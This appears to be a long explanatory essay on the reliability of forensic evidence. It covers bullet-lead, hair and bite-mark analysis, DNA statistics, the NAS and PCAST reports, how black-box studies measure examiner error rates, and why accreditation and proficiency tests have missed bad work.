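For more than three decades, FBI examiners also compared bullets by their chemistry. When they could not match a bullet to a gun, they measured the amounts of seven elements, including arsenic and antimony, in its lead and in the lead of ammunition found with the suspect. If the amounts were close enough for every element, the examiners called the two samples "analytically indistinguishable".

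The dispute was over how many other bullets would have given the same measurements. Nobody seriously disputed the measurements themselves, which an instrument made. Examiners told juries that two bullets probably came from the same box, or from boxes that one company had made on the same day, or, in one early case, from the same hour's production. At Earhart's trial the examiner estimated the chance of two .22 bullets coming from the same batch at 0.000025 percent, "give or take a zero", then acknowledged that the estimate ignored the different types of .22 bullet. Objective measurement doesn't make a finding trustworthy if the inference from it is a guess.

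William Tobin, a retired FBI examiner, began to attack the technique in journals and in court, and the FBI asked the National Academy of Sciences to review it. In 2004, after Texas had executed Earhart, the Academy's committee reported that one melt of lead could produce the equivalent of 12,000 to 35 million .22 bullets, or 240 to 700,000 boxes of 50. The committee concluded that the data did not support linking a bullet to any particular box.

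The FBI's press release stressed that the Academy's committee had approved its instruments, and mentioned the problem with testimony in half a sentence. When the Bureau gave up the technique in 2005, it cited the cost of the equipment and the test's "relative probative value". A month earlier the laboratory's director had written privately, "We cannot afford to be misleading to a jury". The FBI had told the committee that it held more than 71,000 measurements, but handed over 64,869 of them, too late for the committee to analyse. Only the Bureau knew which trials its examiners had testified in, and it declined to name them. In 2007 *The Washington Post* and the television programme *60 Minutes* made the affair widely known. Giannelli, the source for this account, served on the committee and is not neutral, but he quotes the press release and the director's memorandum directly.

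### Hair, and what the exonerations can show

Hair examiners compared more than 20 features of a hair from the crime scene with a sample of perhaps 50 hairs from the suspect. They might compare those features with the range found across the whole sample instead of requiring a single hair to have them all, which made a match easier to find. As with bullet lead, no one knew how many other people would have matched. When a witness said that the suspect "could be" the source, the suspect might have been one of ten possible sources or one of ten million.

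Some witnesses invented numbers. At Gary Nelson's murder trial in Georgia, a state laboratory director claimed the hair on the victim's body could have come from only about 120 of the county's 60,000 Black residents. According to the Death Penalty Information Center, he had never examined the hair. The FBI had examined it and told him it was unsuitable for significant comparison. Nelson spent 11 years on death row.

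In 1989, DNA testing of old evidence began to clear people convicted years before. Three of them, Donald Gates, Kirk Odom and Santae Tribble, had gone to prison in Washington, D.C., partly because of testimony by three different FBI hair examiners. After *The Washington Post* reported on the cases, the FBI and the Justice Department agreed to a wider review, conducted jointly with a defence lawyers' association and the Innocence Project, a legal group that uses DNA evidence to free wrongly convicted people.

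The partners announced the first results in the Innocence Project's *FBI Testimony on Microscopic Hair Analysis Contained Errors in at least 90%* (2015). Examiners had helped to incriminate defendants in 268 of the trials reviewed, and had made erroneous statements in 257 of those (96%). Of the 28 examiners, 26 had made such statements in testimony or reports. At least 35 of the defendants had been sentenced to death, and 33 of their cases contained errors. States had already executed nine of those 33 defendants. According to the Los Angeles Times' *FBI admits it gave flawed hair-analysis testimony in hundreds of trials* (2015), the overstatements favoured prosecutors, and hair examiners had no written standards for testimony until 2012. By 2018 the review had covered 484 cases, and 93% of them contained erroneous testimony.

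The 93% and 96% figures measure how often examiners overstated their findings, not how often they matched the wrong person. *Microscopic Hair Comparison Analysis and Convicting the Innocent* (Cole, Weinstock Paredes and colleagues, 2023) explains that the reviewers looked for three kinds of overstatement: that a hair came from one particular person, that a match had some unfounded probability, and that the examiner's experience showed the conclusion was accurate. The figures do not show in how many of those trials the hair was really the defendant's.

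Cautious testimony can accompany a false match too. Cole and colleagues applied the FBI's criteria to exoneration cases in which state and local examiners had linked the defendant to a hair, and judged the testimony erroneous in only 39%. In the other 61%, the examiners kept to phrases the FBI considers appropriate, such as "consistent with", but this careful wording did not keep innocent people out of prison. Cole and colleagues conclude that the cautious phrases did as much harm as the exaggerated ones. Their data can't quite establish that, because every defendant in the sample was convicted and most juries also heard other evidence.

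They also found that FBI examiners made erroneous statements 86% more often at trial than in their written reports. They think pressure to convict is the most likely explanation. Another possibility is that examiners had time to choose their words in reports but had to improvise in court. A review of only the written reports would have missed many of the errors.

The exonerations prove that errors happen, because a man whom DNA evidence rules out did not leave the biological evidence from the crime. By April 2015, DNA evidence had overturned 329 convictions, 74 of which involved faulty hair evidence. But these cases can't supply an error rate, because no one had counted the comparable trials in which examiners testified to a match. Seventy-four bad cases would be 7.4% of 1,000 such trials, but less than 0.1% of 100,000.

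The count of 74 leaves out some mistakes. DNA can clear a prisoner only if the crime left biological evidence, someone kept it, and a lawyer got it tested, which is more likely for rapes and some murders than for burglaries. Nobody looks for false matches in cases where the jury acquitted, and a missed match that let a guilty person go leaves no one to exonerate. But the count may also include a few correct matches, since an innocent person can leave a hair at a crime scene.

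Statistics from exoneration cases are also misleading if taken as error rates. Cole and colleagues found that hair examiners reported a possible link about seven times in ten in cases involving people who were later exonerated. But a defendant whose hair did not match would have had a better chance of acquittal, so cases with a match are bound to be overrepresented among wrongful convictions.

### Bite marks

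DNA testing also freed people convicted on bite-mark evidence. Keith Harward spent 33 years in prison before DNA cleared him. The Associated Press counted at least 24 men exonerated since 2000 after bite marks had helped to convict them of rape or murder or to charge them with it.

The American Board of Forensic Odontology, which certifies bite-mark examiners, ran a study to defend the technique. It showed photographs of 100 injuries to 39 of its certified examiners, who had 20 years' experience on average. The examiners first had to decide whether the photographs of each injury showed enough to tell if it was a human bite. All 39 agreed in only four cases, and at least 90% of them agreed in 20. After two more questions, about whether the injury was a human bite and whether it showed distinct tooth marks, only eight cases still had 90% agreement. The study tested only whether the examiners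 agreed, but when they contradicted each other, they could not all have been right.

The board presented the results at a conference in 2015, then postponed publication to redesign and rerun the study. The Texas Forensic Science Commission, created after a scandal at Houston's old police laboratory, blamed "political and organizational pressures" for the delay. In 2016 the commission recommended that courts stop admitting bite-mark testimony for the time being. Texas had imprisoned Steven Chaney for 28 years largely on such evidence.

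The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, later reviewed the research behind the technique. Its report, *Bitemark Analysis* (Sauerwein, Butler and colleagues, 2023), found a lack of support for the technique's three main premises: that each person's teeth are unique, that skin accurately records these unique features, and that examiners can accurately capture and interpret the marks. NIST published a draft in 2022 and made only minor changes after public comment.

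The earlier evidence did not persuade all prosecutors. In April 2017 Harward described his case to a federal commission on forensic science. The next day, the chairman of the National District Attorneys Association told the commission that his organisation considered bite-mark evidence a "reliable science".

### Who found the errors

The evidence that broke confidence in these techniques came mostly from people the laboratories did not control. Spanish police had their own copy of the Madrid print, and defence lawyers could ask a judge to order a DNA test. Tobin could speak freely because he had retired.

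The institutions helped expose their own errors. The FBI published the 2002 study showing that hair examiners had made false associations, commissioned the Academy's bullet-lead review, and joined the hair review. The dentists designed their own study. But the institutions tended to soften or delay bad news when they controlled its release, as the FBI did with its bullet data and the dentists with their results. The joint hair review began ten years after the FBI published its 2002 study.

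Scandals are a biased sample, as Power's critics said of the failed audits he discussed. Newspapers don't report the mistakes that laboratories catch before trial, so these cases can't show how often internal checks work. They do show that those checks can fail for decades when the whole profession shares the error. When 26 of 28 hair examiners had overstated their findings, a second examiner was unlikely to correct the first.

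### Why DNA analysis fared better

Outside critics challenged DNA analysis within a few years of its reaching the courts. In 1987, prosecutors in the Bronx accused Joseph Castro of murdering a woman and her child, and a private company reported that blood on his watch matched the woman's. Two defence lawyers, Barry Scheck and Peter Neufeld, brought in academic geneticists. Scientists who had testified for each side then met without the lawyers and agreed that the company's data were too poor to support a match. In 1989, before any trial, the judge excluded the match. Castro later pleaded guilty and admitted that the blood was the woman's, so the company's conclusion was correct even though its data did not support it. Scheck and Neufeld later founded the Innocence Project.

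The next dispute was about statistics. Laboratories calculated how rare a DNA profile was by multiplying the frequencies of its parts. If one person in ten has the observed type at each of four places in the genome, and the types are independent, one person in 10,000 has all four. In 1991 the geneticists Richard Lewontin and Daniel Hartl objected that people often have children within their own ethnic group, so a type that is rare in the country may be common in the suspect's community. If one person in five there had the observed type at each place, the same calculation would give one in 625.

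In 1992 a National Research Council committee recommended deliberately conservative estimates of how common a DNA profile is. By 1996 researchers had much more data on how DNA types vary between populations, and a second committee replaced the 1992 rule with a correction for that variation. Hair and bite-mark examiners had no population frequencies to debate and had never gone through a similar process.

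Part of the reason is that genetics was also studied outside crime laboratories. University geneticists and statisticians could read the companies' data, and their careers did not depend on the police. In 1991 Saks and his colleague Jonathan Koehler urged the rest of forensic science to test its claims in the same way and publish the results, but little changed.

Even so, the reviews settled only part of the question. A match probability is the chance that a random person shares the profile, and it doesn't include the chance that the laboratory mixed up two samples. If a mix-up creates a false match once in 1,000 cases, a match probability of one in a billion makes the evidence seem far stronger to jurors than it is. The 1992 committee wanted proficiency tests, including blind ones, to measure laboratory error. The 1996 committee opposed including an error rate in the match probability and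 preferred letting the defence retest the sample. Neither approach could guarantee honest work, as a later DNA scandal in Colorado showed.

### The 2009 report

In 2006, Congress asked the National Academy of Sciences to study forensic science as a whole. Its committee concluded in *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States* (2009) that nuclear DNA analysis was the only method that had been rigorously shown to connect evidence to a specific person consistently and with high certainty. (Nuclear DNA comes from the cell's nucleus and distinguishes people far better than mitochondrial DNA.) The committee found too few studies to establish how reliable and repeatable firearms identification was, called for more research on fingerprints, and described testimony linking hairs to particular defendants as "highly unreliable".

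The committee found little data on error rates. It called the claim that fingerprint comparison had a zero error rate "not scientifically plausible" and recommended research to measure how accurate forensic methods were. This was a weaker criticism than saying the methods did not work. Fingerprint examiners might have been right nearly all the time, but neither they nor the courts had evidence showing how often, so the public's confidence in them was unwarranted even if later research showed they were accurate.

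The committee also worried that most laboratories belonged to police departments or other law enforcement agencies. A laboratory director who reports to a police chief has to compete for money with the department's other needs, such as patrol cars, and may come to see the work as helping to win cases. The committee recommended taking public laboratories out of the administrative control of police and prosecutors. It also recommended an independent federal institute to oversee the field, which Congress never created.

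The committee called the courts "utterly ineffective" at dealing with the lack of validation, and its report did little to change them. In a 2014 Ohio case, an expert still testified that scientists generally accepted bite-mark evidence. A Pennsylvania judge admitted some bite-mark testimony in 2017 after prosecutors pointed out that no court had excluded such testimony because of the 2009 report. By then, however, researchers had begun testing examiners on samples of known origin, as the committee had asked.

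## How is the error rate of an expert judgment measured?

An examiner's past cases cannot supply an error rate, because nobody knows the right answers. A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit testified that the rate was one error in 11 million cases, because the FBI had made 11 million identifications in 11 years and only one was known to be wrong. This calculation counts every undiscovered error as a correct identification. *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), a report by the White House panel PCAST, criticised the testimony and set out how to measure error instead.

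### What PCAST required

PCAST distinguished objective methods, which leave little or nothing to judgment, from subjective ones such as comparing bullets by eye. Outsiders can check each step of an objective method, but firearms examiners use no numerical rule that outsiders could inspect. Their professional body, the Association of Firearm and Tool Mark Examiners (AFTE), allows an identification when marks show "sufficient agreement", which it defines as the examiner's being convinced that the items are extremely unlikely to have different origins. PCAST called this definition circular. Because the matching rule exists only in the examiner's head, researchers can test it only by its results. In a black-box study, they give many examiners many comparisons with known answers and count the mistakes, without asking how the examiners decided.

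A method has foundational validity, in PCAST's terms, if studies have shown it to be repeatable (an examiner who sees the same samples again gives the same answer), reproducible (different examiners agree) and accurate, at levels that suit its use. Showing accuracy requires estimates of both the false positive rate and sensitivity, the share of same-source pairs that examiners correctly identify. Validity as applied requires evidence that the examiner in a particular case can use the method reliably and did so, and that the samples in the studies resemble the evidence in that case. The resemblance matters because a low error rate on clear fingerprints is little evidence of a low error rate on smudged ones.

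PCAST also set conditions for the studies. Nobody who deals with the examiners may know the answers, the researchers must choose their analysis before they see the results, and people with no stake in the outcome must run or oversee the work. Other scientists must have access to the data, and separate groups must reach similar conclusions. Experience, certification, accreditation and consensus among practitioners cannot replace such studies, because, as PCAST noted, pseudosciences have professional practices too.

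A perfect score doesn't establish that the true error rate is zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of 100 independent examinations without an error is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰. That chance is 5% when *p* is about 3%, and lower for any higher rate. This 3% is the upper 95% confidence bound, which PCAST wanted jurors to hear alongside the observed rate. After only ten examinations without an error, the bound is 26%.

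By these standards, PCAST accepted fingerprint comparison and DNA analysis of samples from one person or a simple mixture. For complex DNA mixtures, it found support only within a limited range. It found no studies establishing the validity of bite-mark comparison, hair comparison or matching a shoeprint to one particular shoe. Firearms comparison fell short because only one suitable study existed. PCAST left decisions about admissibility to the courts.

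### The objections and the addendum

The Justice Department said on the day the report appeared that the panel had ignored numerous studies that seemed to meet the panel's own criteria, an omission that "discredits the PCAST report as a thorough evaluation of scientific validity". In its *Comments on* the PCAST report (2016), the FBI agreed that forensic science needed high standards but called the panel's criteria "subjectively derived". The National District Attorneys Association (2016) wrote to President Obama of its "substantial concern" about the report's logic.

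PCAST then asked its critics for the missing studies. Twenty-six parties replied, citing more than 400 papers, most of which the panel had already reviewed. According to PCAST's addendum (2017), the Justice Department told the panel in late December that it had no additional studies to offer, so the department's original complaint no longer stands. The complaint about subjective criteria is stronger, since no statistical rule makes two studies enough and one too few. But the panel's basic demand that someone measure the error rate doesn't depend on how many studies it required.

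Several forensic organisations argued that they could establish validity without measuring error rates. They pointed to research on how much fingerprints or hairs vary, to training, and to examiners' judgment. Fingerprint specialists compared themselves to physicians, who often treat patients on the basis of experience. PCAST replied that a physician acts with the patient's consent and for the patient's benefit, whereas the law requires expert testimony to rest on reliable methods. It added that none of the respondents had named another way to establish that a subjective method works. Hair specialists conceded that nobody knew their error rate, which PCAST considered the central issue, but denied that this made their discipline any less scientific.

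The fingerprint specialists had a better argument about funding. They feared that a rush of black-box studies would take limited money away from research into objective methods that could eventually replace judgment by eye. PCAST largely agreed where studies had already established a method's accuracy, as with fingerprints. Where they had not, it said a discipline could stop offering the subjective testimony and develop an objective method instead.

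Some prosecutors attacked the panel itself. Benjamin Kaminar, a Texas prosecutor advising colleagues on how to answer defence lawyers, points out that almost none of its members came from a forensic discipline and that nobody had peer-reviewed its report. The first point is weak, because people can count wrong answers without knowing how to compare bullets. The second is fair, although PCAST published its calculations, so critics could check them. Kaminar's strongest objection is that the studies test examiners working alone, while accredited laboratories have a second examiner verify the work. Whether verification lowers the error rate depends on what the second examiner knows, and the fingerprint studies offer some evidence about that.

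### How researchers build the test

A large firearms study by the FBI and the Energy Department's Ames Laboratory illustrates the steps in measuring an error rate. Chumbley, Morris and colleagues first reported its accuracy results in *Accuracy, Repeatability, and Reproducibility of Firearm Comparisons Part 1* (2021). Monson, Smith and Peters published a peer-reviewed version, *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*, in 2022.

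The researchers first advertised for volunteers through AFTE, at professional meetings and on email lists. They excluded the FBI's own examiners to avoid a conflict of interest. Of 256 examiners who expressed interest, 173 took part, with a median of nine years' experience.

FBI staff then fired more than 28,000 rounds from Beretta, Ruger and Jimenez pistols and collected the bullets and cartridge cases. To make the comparisons hard, they chose ammunition with steel cases and steel-jacketed bullets, which mark less readily than softer metals. They also mostly used guns with consecutively manufactured barrels and slides, which are likely to share subclass marks.

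Each packet held 15 bullet comparisons and 15 cartridge-case comparisons. In each comparison, the examiner compared one questioned item with two known items from a single gun. About a third were same-source pairs, in which the same gun had fired the questioned and known items. The share varied from packet to packet so that examiners could not work out how many matches to expect. In different-source pairs, the questioned item came from another gun of the same make and model. Using different models would have made the test easier, because examiners could have ruled out a match from class characteristics alone.

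This was an open-set design, in which the gun that fired the questioned item may be missing from the test. Many older studies used closed sets. In one, examiners received 15 questioned bullets and known samples from ten consecutively rifled barrels, and every questioned bullet came from one of the ten. An examiner could get a perfect score by pairing each bullet with the closest sample. In casework, the closest sample may come from the wrong gun.

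Across four closed-set studies, PCAST counted two false positives in 10,230 answers. In an open-set study of cartridge cases that the Ames Laboratory ran in 2014, 218 examiners made 22 false positives in 1,443 conclusive answers on different-source pairs, or 1.5%, with an upper bound of 2.2%. The open-set rate was more than 50 times the closed-set rate. A committee of firearms specialists defended the closed design, arguing that examiners often begin a case by sorting a group of cartridge cases. PCAST replied that examiners do not testify about sorting. Kaminar still recommends the ten-barrel study to prosecutors, citing 7,605 bullets and no false positives.

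Examiners in the FBI/Ames study worked alone and returned one of AFTE's conclusions: identification, elimination, unsuitable, or one of three grades of inconclusive. One team dealt with the examiners and another scored their conclusions. The scorers did not know whose work they had, and the first team did not know the correct answers. The scorers compared each conclusion with the gun recorded for each bar code.

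### Fingerprints in 2011 and 2025

The FBI and Noblis, a nonprofit research company, had published the model for this design in 2011. They showed 169 examiners about 100 pairs of prints each, from a pool of 744. To make the different-source pairs resemble the Madrid problem, they searched a database of 58 million fingerprints and used one of the closest wrong candidates. The Office of Justice Programs, part of the Justice Department, puts the rate of false positives at 0.1% and that of false negatives at 7.5%. PCAST left out inconclusive answers and calculated six false positives in 3,628 examinations, or 0.17%, with an upper bound of 0.33%, or one error in 306. Mock jurors in a separate experiment had guessed an error rate of one in 5.5 million.

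The only other study that PCAST considered well designed came from the Miami-Dade police. The examiners made 42 false positives in 995 conclusive examinations, or 4.2%. The researchers suspected that 35 of these were clerical slips, but PCAST refused to subtract them after the fact. Without them the rate would be 0.7%. Kaminar cites fingerprint specialists who think the researchers also undercounted the opportunities for error, because each questioned print came with several reference prints. These specialists put the corrected rate at 1.1%. Both corrections are plausible, but the researchers could have avoided the dispute by settling the scoring rules beforehand.

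These studies also bear on Kaminar's point about verification. The Justice Department suggested to PCAST that one could multiply the error rates of two examiners. At the 2011 rate, that would give one false match in about 365,000, but a deceptive pair of prints may fool both examiners. Still, five of the six false positives in 2011 were on pairs that a large majority of examiners had correctly excluded, so an independent second opinion would probably have caught most of them. In the Miami-Dade study, second examiners looked at 15 of the 42 false positives and repeated none. PCAST accepted that blind verification would probably reduce false positives but knew of no study that measured by how much. The FBI's verifier in the Mayfield case knew the first examiner's conclusion, so neither study's result is much evidence about verification of that kind.

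In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, the 2011 team retested some of the same examiners after about seven months. The examiners repeated none of their false positives but about 30% of their false exclusions.

The FBI has since replaced its fingerprint database with a larger one that can return wrong candidates even more similar to the print from the scene. *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this had made false matches more common. The study gave 156 examiners 100 pairs of prints each, 80 from different sources, and analysed 14,224 responses. On different-source pairs, examiners made a false identification in 0.2% of responses, correctly excluded the source in 69.8%, called the comparison inconclusive in 12.9% and judged the print unusable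 in 17.2%. On same-source pairs, they made the identification in 62.6% of responses and wrongly excluded the source in 4.2%.

Hicklin and colleagues found no evidence that false identifications had increased. Their 0.2% rate includes inconclusive and unusable responses in the total. Without those, the rate is about 0.29%, which is higher than the 0.17% PCAST gives for the 2011 study but within that study's upper bound. The notes to the podcast episode *Noblis-FBI Black Box 2 Fingerprint Study* give a count of 23 false identifications, 13 of them by one participant, who wrongly matched at least 16% of the different-source pairs. Without that participant, the rate among conclusive answers would be roughly 0.13%, so one person more than doubled the measured rate. No two examiners made the same false identification, but a second examiner reproduced 15% of the false exclusions.

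### One set of answers, three error rates

The FBI/Ames team reported false positive rates of 0.656% for bullets and 0.933% for cartridge cases, and false negative rates of 2.87% and 1.87%, respectively. These rates depend on how inconclusive answers are counted. The table gives the usable bullet answers, then the results of scoring them in three ways.

| | Different-source bullets | Same-source bullets |
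|---|---|---|
| Identification | 20 | 1,076 |
| Inconclusive | 1,861 | 288 |
| Elimination | 961 | 41 |
| Total | 2,842 | 1,405 |
| Error rate, inconclusives counted as correct | 0.70% | 2.9% |
| Error rate, inconclusives left out | 2.0% | 3.7% |
| Error rate, inconclusives counted as errors | 66.2% | 23.4% |

For the different-source bullets, counting inconclusives as correct means dividing the 20 false positives by all 2,842 answers. Leaving them out means dividing by the 981 answers that reached a conclusion. Counting them as errors adds 1,861 to the 20 before dividing by 2,842. (The published figure of 0.656% is slightly below 0.70% because it comes from a statistical model that allows examiners to have different error rates.)

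Monson and colleagues, who did not count inconclusive answers as errors, argue that such an answer makes no claim about the source and so cannot be false. Some bullets carry too few marks for anyone to decide, and an examiner who declines to guess protects innocent people. In their view, adding inconclusives to false positives would mix a dangerous mistake with a harmless one. This seems right when the question is whether to blame an individual examiner.

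*The Neglected Error* (2024) reports the psychologist Nicholas Scurich's objection that an inconclusive answer should not be "a pass". If inconclusive answers carry no penalty, an examiner facing a hard test item can avoid any risk of error by declining to decide. PCAST shared this concern and gave the extreme example of a method that produces 990 inconclusives, ten false positives and no correct answers in 1,000 trials. Reporting a 1% error rate would be misleading, since every conclusive answer was wrong. PCAST therefore wanted the error rate calculated among conclusive answers, because prosecutors use those against defendants.

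But a juror who hears an identification needs to know how much more often examiners identify same-source bullets than different-source ones. In this study they identified 76.6% of the same-source bullets and 0.70% of the others, a likelihood ratio of about 109. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that the pistol fired the bullet should raise that to about 99%, and someone who started at 10% should raise it to about 92%. The two identification rates count inconclusives in the total. Leaving them out gives a ratio of 47, which understates the evidence unless the juror separately accounts for examiners reaching a conclusion far more often when the bullets match. PCAST's imaginary method does no better on this measure, since its ratio would be zero.

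The figure of 109 applies to casework only if examiners are as cautious there as they were in the study. If they had called one in fifty of the study's 1,861 inconclusives an identification, the false positives would have risen from 20 to 57, and the ratio would have fallen to about 38. *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility*, a 2023 paper, acknowledges that little is known about where examiners set their thresholds in real cases. Scurich's worry is therefore serious even if an inconclusive is not a mistake.

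Inconclusive answers were also evidence that the bullets came from different guns. Examiners gave that answer for 65% of different-source bullets and 20% of same-source bullets, so it should roughly triple a juror's odds that another gun was responsible. AFTE's first grade of inconclusive, some agreement but too little for an identification, was about equally common for both kinds of pair. The third grade, disagreement that falls short of an elimination, was ten times as common when the guns were different. A laboratory that reports only "inconclusive", without the grade, withholds evidence that would often help the defendant.

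The 66.2% figure is a poor estimate of how often examiners are wrong, but it does show how seldom the method rules out a gun that did not fire the bullet. Examiners eliminated only 34% of the different-source bullets. Monson and colleagues offer three reasons: the examiners could not fire the gun themselves, they did not know how many shots separated the samples, and 7% of them worked under policies that forbid eliminating a gun on individual marks alone.

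Some researchers would compare each inconclusive decision with a panel's consensus and treat only those that differ from it as suspect. Monson and colleagues give a reason to be cautious about this approach. In a study of palm prints, 45 identifications contradicted a consensus to exclude, and the consensus was wrong in 36 of those cases.

An average ratio also doesn't show how much comparisons vary. Aggadi, Zeller and Busey (2024), in *Quantifying the strength of firearms comparisons based on error rate studies*, reanalysed the same bullet data and estimated a ratio for each pairing of guns from the spread of examiners' answers. For one same-source pairing, 30 of 52 examiners reported an identification, and the ratio was about 5. For another, all 26 examiners did, and the ratio was about 118,000. They think the word "identification" implies a ratio of 10,000 or more. Of the 17 pairings in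 their published list that most examiners identified, only one reached that level. The individual ratios depend on the assumptions of their model, especially at the extremes, but the split among the 52 examiners appears in the raw answers.

### Whose error rate is it?

In the FBI/Ames study, 13 of the 173 examiners made 54 of the 112 errors. If the errors had fallen at random on equally skilled examiners, the 13 with the most errors would have made about 30. Errors were also concentrated in the 2014 Ames study, where five of 218 examiners made 20 of the 22 false positives. About 80% of the FBI/Ames participants made no errors on bullets, while the worst wrongly identified four of 18 different-source pairs. The average error rate therefore describes few examiners, and a defendant needs to know which kind of examiner is testifying. PCAST's separate requirement of validity as applied is meant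 to address this.

Volunteers may also differ from examiners who don't take part. PCAST cites the researcher Jonathan Koehler's view that better examiners are more likely to volunteer. Monson and colleagues say they could not control who chose to join their study. They advertised widely and found no link between errors and experience or type of training, but they could compare only the people who took part. Following PCAST's design recommendations, such as open sets and independent scoring, doesn't make volunteers representative. But according to *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies* (2022), many researchers assumed that following them would let them state an error rate for the whole discipline.

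Missing answers cause a related problem, which *Hierarchical Bayesian non-response models for error rates in forensic black-box studies* addresses. Suppose 100 examiners each receive ten easy different-source pairs and ten hard ones, never err on the easy ones, and err on 4% of the hard ones. If they answer everything, the false positive rate is 2%. If they skip half the hard pairs, it appears to be 1.3%, although nobody has become more accurate. In the FBI/Ames study, examiners completed different numbers of comparisons, and the researchers excluded from the rates the items that examiners called unsuitable. In the 2011 fingerprint study, according to *A Bayesian approach for the analysis of error rate studies* (2019), researchers removed 27 of 16,900 possible conclusions because of data-entry errors or duplicate submissions. Those 27 were a tiny share of the total but more than four times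 the number of false positives, so even a few false positives among them would have noticeably raised the false positive rate.

The same paper explains why thousands of answers can give a less precise error rate than their number implies. Answers from the same examiner tend to be right or wrong together, as do answers about the same difficult pair of prints. The ordinary formula for a confidence interval assumes that every answer is independent. For the FBI/Ames bullets, it would give a false positive rate between about 0.43% and 1.09%. When Chumbley and colleagues allowed for differences between examiners, the interval widened to 0.31% to 1.42%. They acknowledged that their model did not cover the effects of the type of gun or the order of firing.

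False eliminations, or false negatives, have received less attention than false positives. PCAST concentrated on false positives because they can lead directly to wrongful convictions, although it noted that false negatives can contribute too. For example, if investigators know that one of two guns fired a bullet, wrongly eliminating the gun that fired it incriminates the owner of the other. A palm-print study in the *Interpol review of fingermarks and other body impressions 2019–2022* had a false negative rate of 9.5% and a false positive rate of 0.7%. According to the review, all the studies showed this preference for avoiding false identifications at the expense of false exclusions. *The Neglected Error* adds that an examiner can lower the measured false negative rate by calling a doubtful pair inconclusive instead of eliminating it.

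The measured error rates may be lower than those in casework. The researchers' main defence is that they made the test unusually hard, so their rates may be an upper limit, but this assumes that real evidence is easier. Monson and colleagues themselves note that it can be worse, because real bullets hit walls, corrode, and get trodden on. Examiners in real cases may also know what the police expect, which PCAST thought could push casework error rates above the measured ones.

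Firearms examiners can now cite more than one open-set study, as PCAST had asked. Monson and colleagues list seven others, all with false positive rates below 1%, though most were small and inconclusives are not treated the same way in all the published rates. The Ames Laboratory ran both the 2014 study and the FBI/Ames study, so those two do not provide the separate groups that PCAST wanted. The FBI funded the later study and employs all three researchers who wrote the 2022 paper.

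The recent fingerprint work goes further by making its data public. To and Cuellar (2026) describe the dataset for other statisticians in *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025*. *On the Continuum of Foundational Validity*, a 2025 paper, treats validity as a matter of degree. That fits this evidence better than a verdict of valid or invalid, since the second large study to test fingerprint examiners on difficult database candidates appeared only that year.

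Every examiner in these studies knew they were taking part in a study. PCAST warned that people perform differently when they know they are being tested, and recommended slipping test samples into ordinary casework. Monson and colleagues reply that a national study could not do this, because researchers must obtain participants' consent and might mix test bullets with real evidence. A single laboratory can do it, as Houston's has with its mock cases.

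## Why did accreditation and announced tests miss bad work?

A black-box study measures how often a group of volunteers is wrong, but a court wants to know about one laboratory and one examiner. Laboratories usually answer by pointing to their accreditation and their examiners' scores on proficiency tests. Both checks have missed serious failures. In Colorado, a DNA analyst altered data for about 15 years in a laboratory that was accredited the whole time. Examiners almost always pass announced tests, but in one such test in 2023, more than a fifth of the firearms examiners who took it matched a bullet to a gun that had not fired it.

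### What an assessor checks

The Colorado Bureau of Investigation's laboratories do about half of the state's DNA evidence testing, according to the Colorado Office of the State Auditor's *Forensic Services Section DNA Evidence Testing* (2026). The ANSI National Accreditation Board accredits them, as well as Houston's laboratory. Hurley's *Surveillance Assessment* (2025), the board's report on its April 2025 check of the Colorado laboratories, summarises what ISO/IEC 17025 requires.

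An accredited laboratory must commit to impartiality, define who is responsible for what, and train, test and authorise its staff. It must maintain its equipment, track every item of evidence, use suitable methods, and keep records that support its reports. It must also control its documents, audit itself and correct its mistakes promptly. Assessors compare the laboratory's practice with these requirements and with its own manuals by reading records and watching people work.

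Hurley states that the results rest on a sample of the records, locations and staff available at the time. A more basic limit is that assessors don't know the true answer in the cases they read, however many they sample. They can see that an examiner followed the procedure, documented the marks and had a colleague sign the report, but the file could look the same if the bullet came from another gun.

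Annual proficiency tests are the part of the system in which somebody does know the right answer.

### The bullet test of 2023

Many laboratories buy these tests from a private company, Collaborative Testing Services (CTS). In its firearms test, an examiner receives known bullets or cartridge cases from one gun and four questioned ones. For each questioned item, the examiner answers yes (the same gun fired it), no, or inconclusive. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (Scurich and Albright, 2026) reports that error rates on these tests are usually 1% or less and that examiners cite their perfect scores in court.

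Scurich and Albright have both criticised firearms identification before, but their evidence about the tests comes largely from others. They quote a 2016 document from a federal commission on forensic science, which described proficiency tests as "relatively easy for a competent analyst to pass". According to the same document, the president of CTS acknowledged being under commercial pressure to make the tests easier. The pressure is understandable, since a laboratory that buys a hard test may have to explain its examiners' failures to defence lawyers. CTS says that its tests do not establish an error rate for the industry, but people in court often treat them as if they did.

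An easy test is weak evidence of skill because poor examiners pass it too, so a pass has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

CTS's Test 23-5262 was harder. According to the firearms examiners' association AFTE (2024), CTS told participants that the three known bullets came from the suspect's CZ gun. None of the four questioned bullets came from that gun. Items 2, 3 and 5 came from one other gun, and item 4 came from a gun with a different type of rifling, so examiners could rule it out on class characteristics alone. About 280 examiners answered as follows.

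| | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 (easy) | Item 5 | Items 2, 3 and 5 together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (wrong) | 57 | 51 | 1 | 53 | 161 |
| No (right) | 88 | 92 | 275 | 92 | 272 |
| Inconclusive | 135 | 137 | 3 | 135 | 407 |
| Total | 280 | 280 | 279 | 280 | 840 |

On the three hard items, 161 of 840 answers (19.2%) were false positives. Excluding inconclusive answers, as PCAST would have done, raises the rate to 37.2% (161 of 433). Scurich and Albright report a rate of up to 35%, but their own counts give 37.2%. In the FBI/Ames study, where the researchers also made the bullets hard to compare, the rate with inconclusive answers included was 0.70%.

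The 840 answers are weaker evidence than their number suggests. An examiner who noticed that items 2, 3 and 5 matched one another would naturally give all three the same answer, so one misjudgment often produced three errors. About 22% of the examiners, some 62 people, made all of the false positives, an average of 2.6 each. This share of examiners is no more reassuring than the share of wrong answers, but it summarizes the results better.

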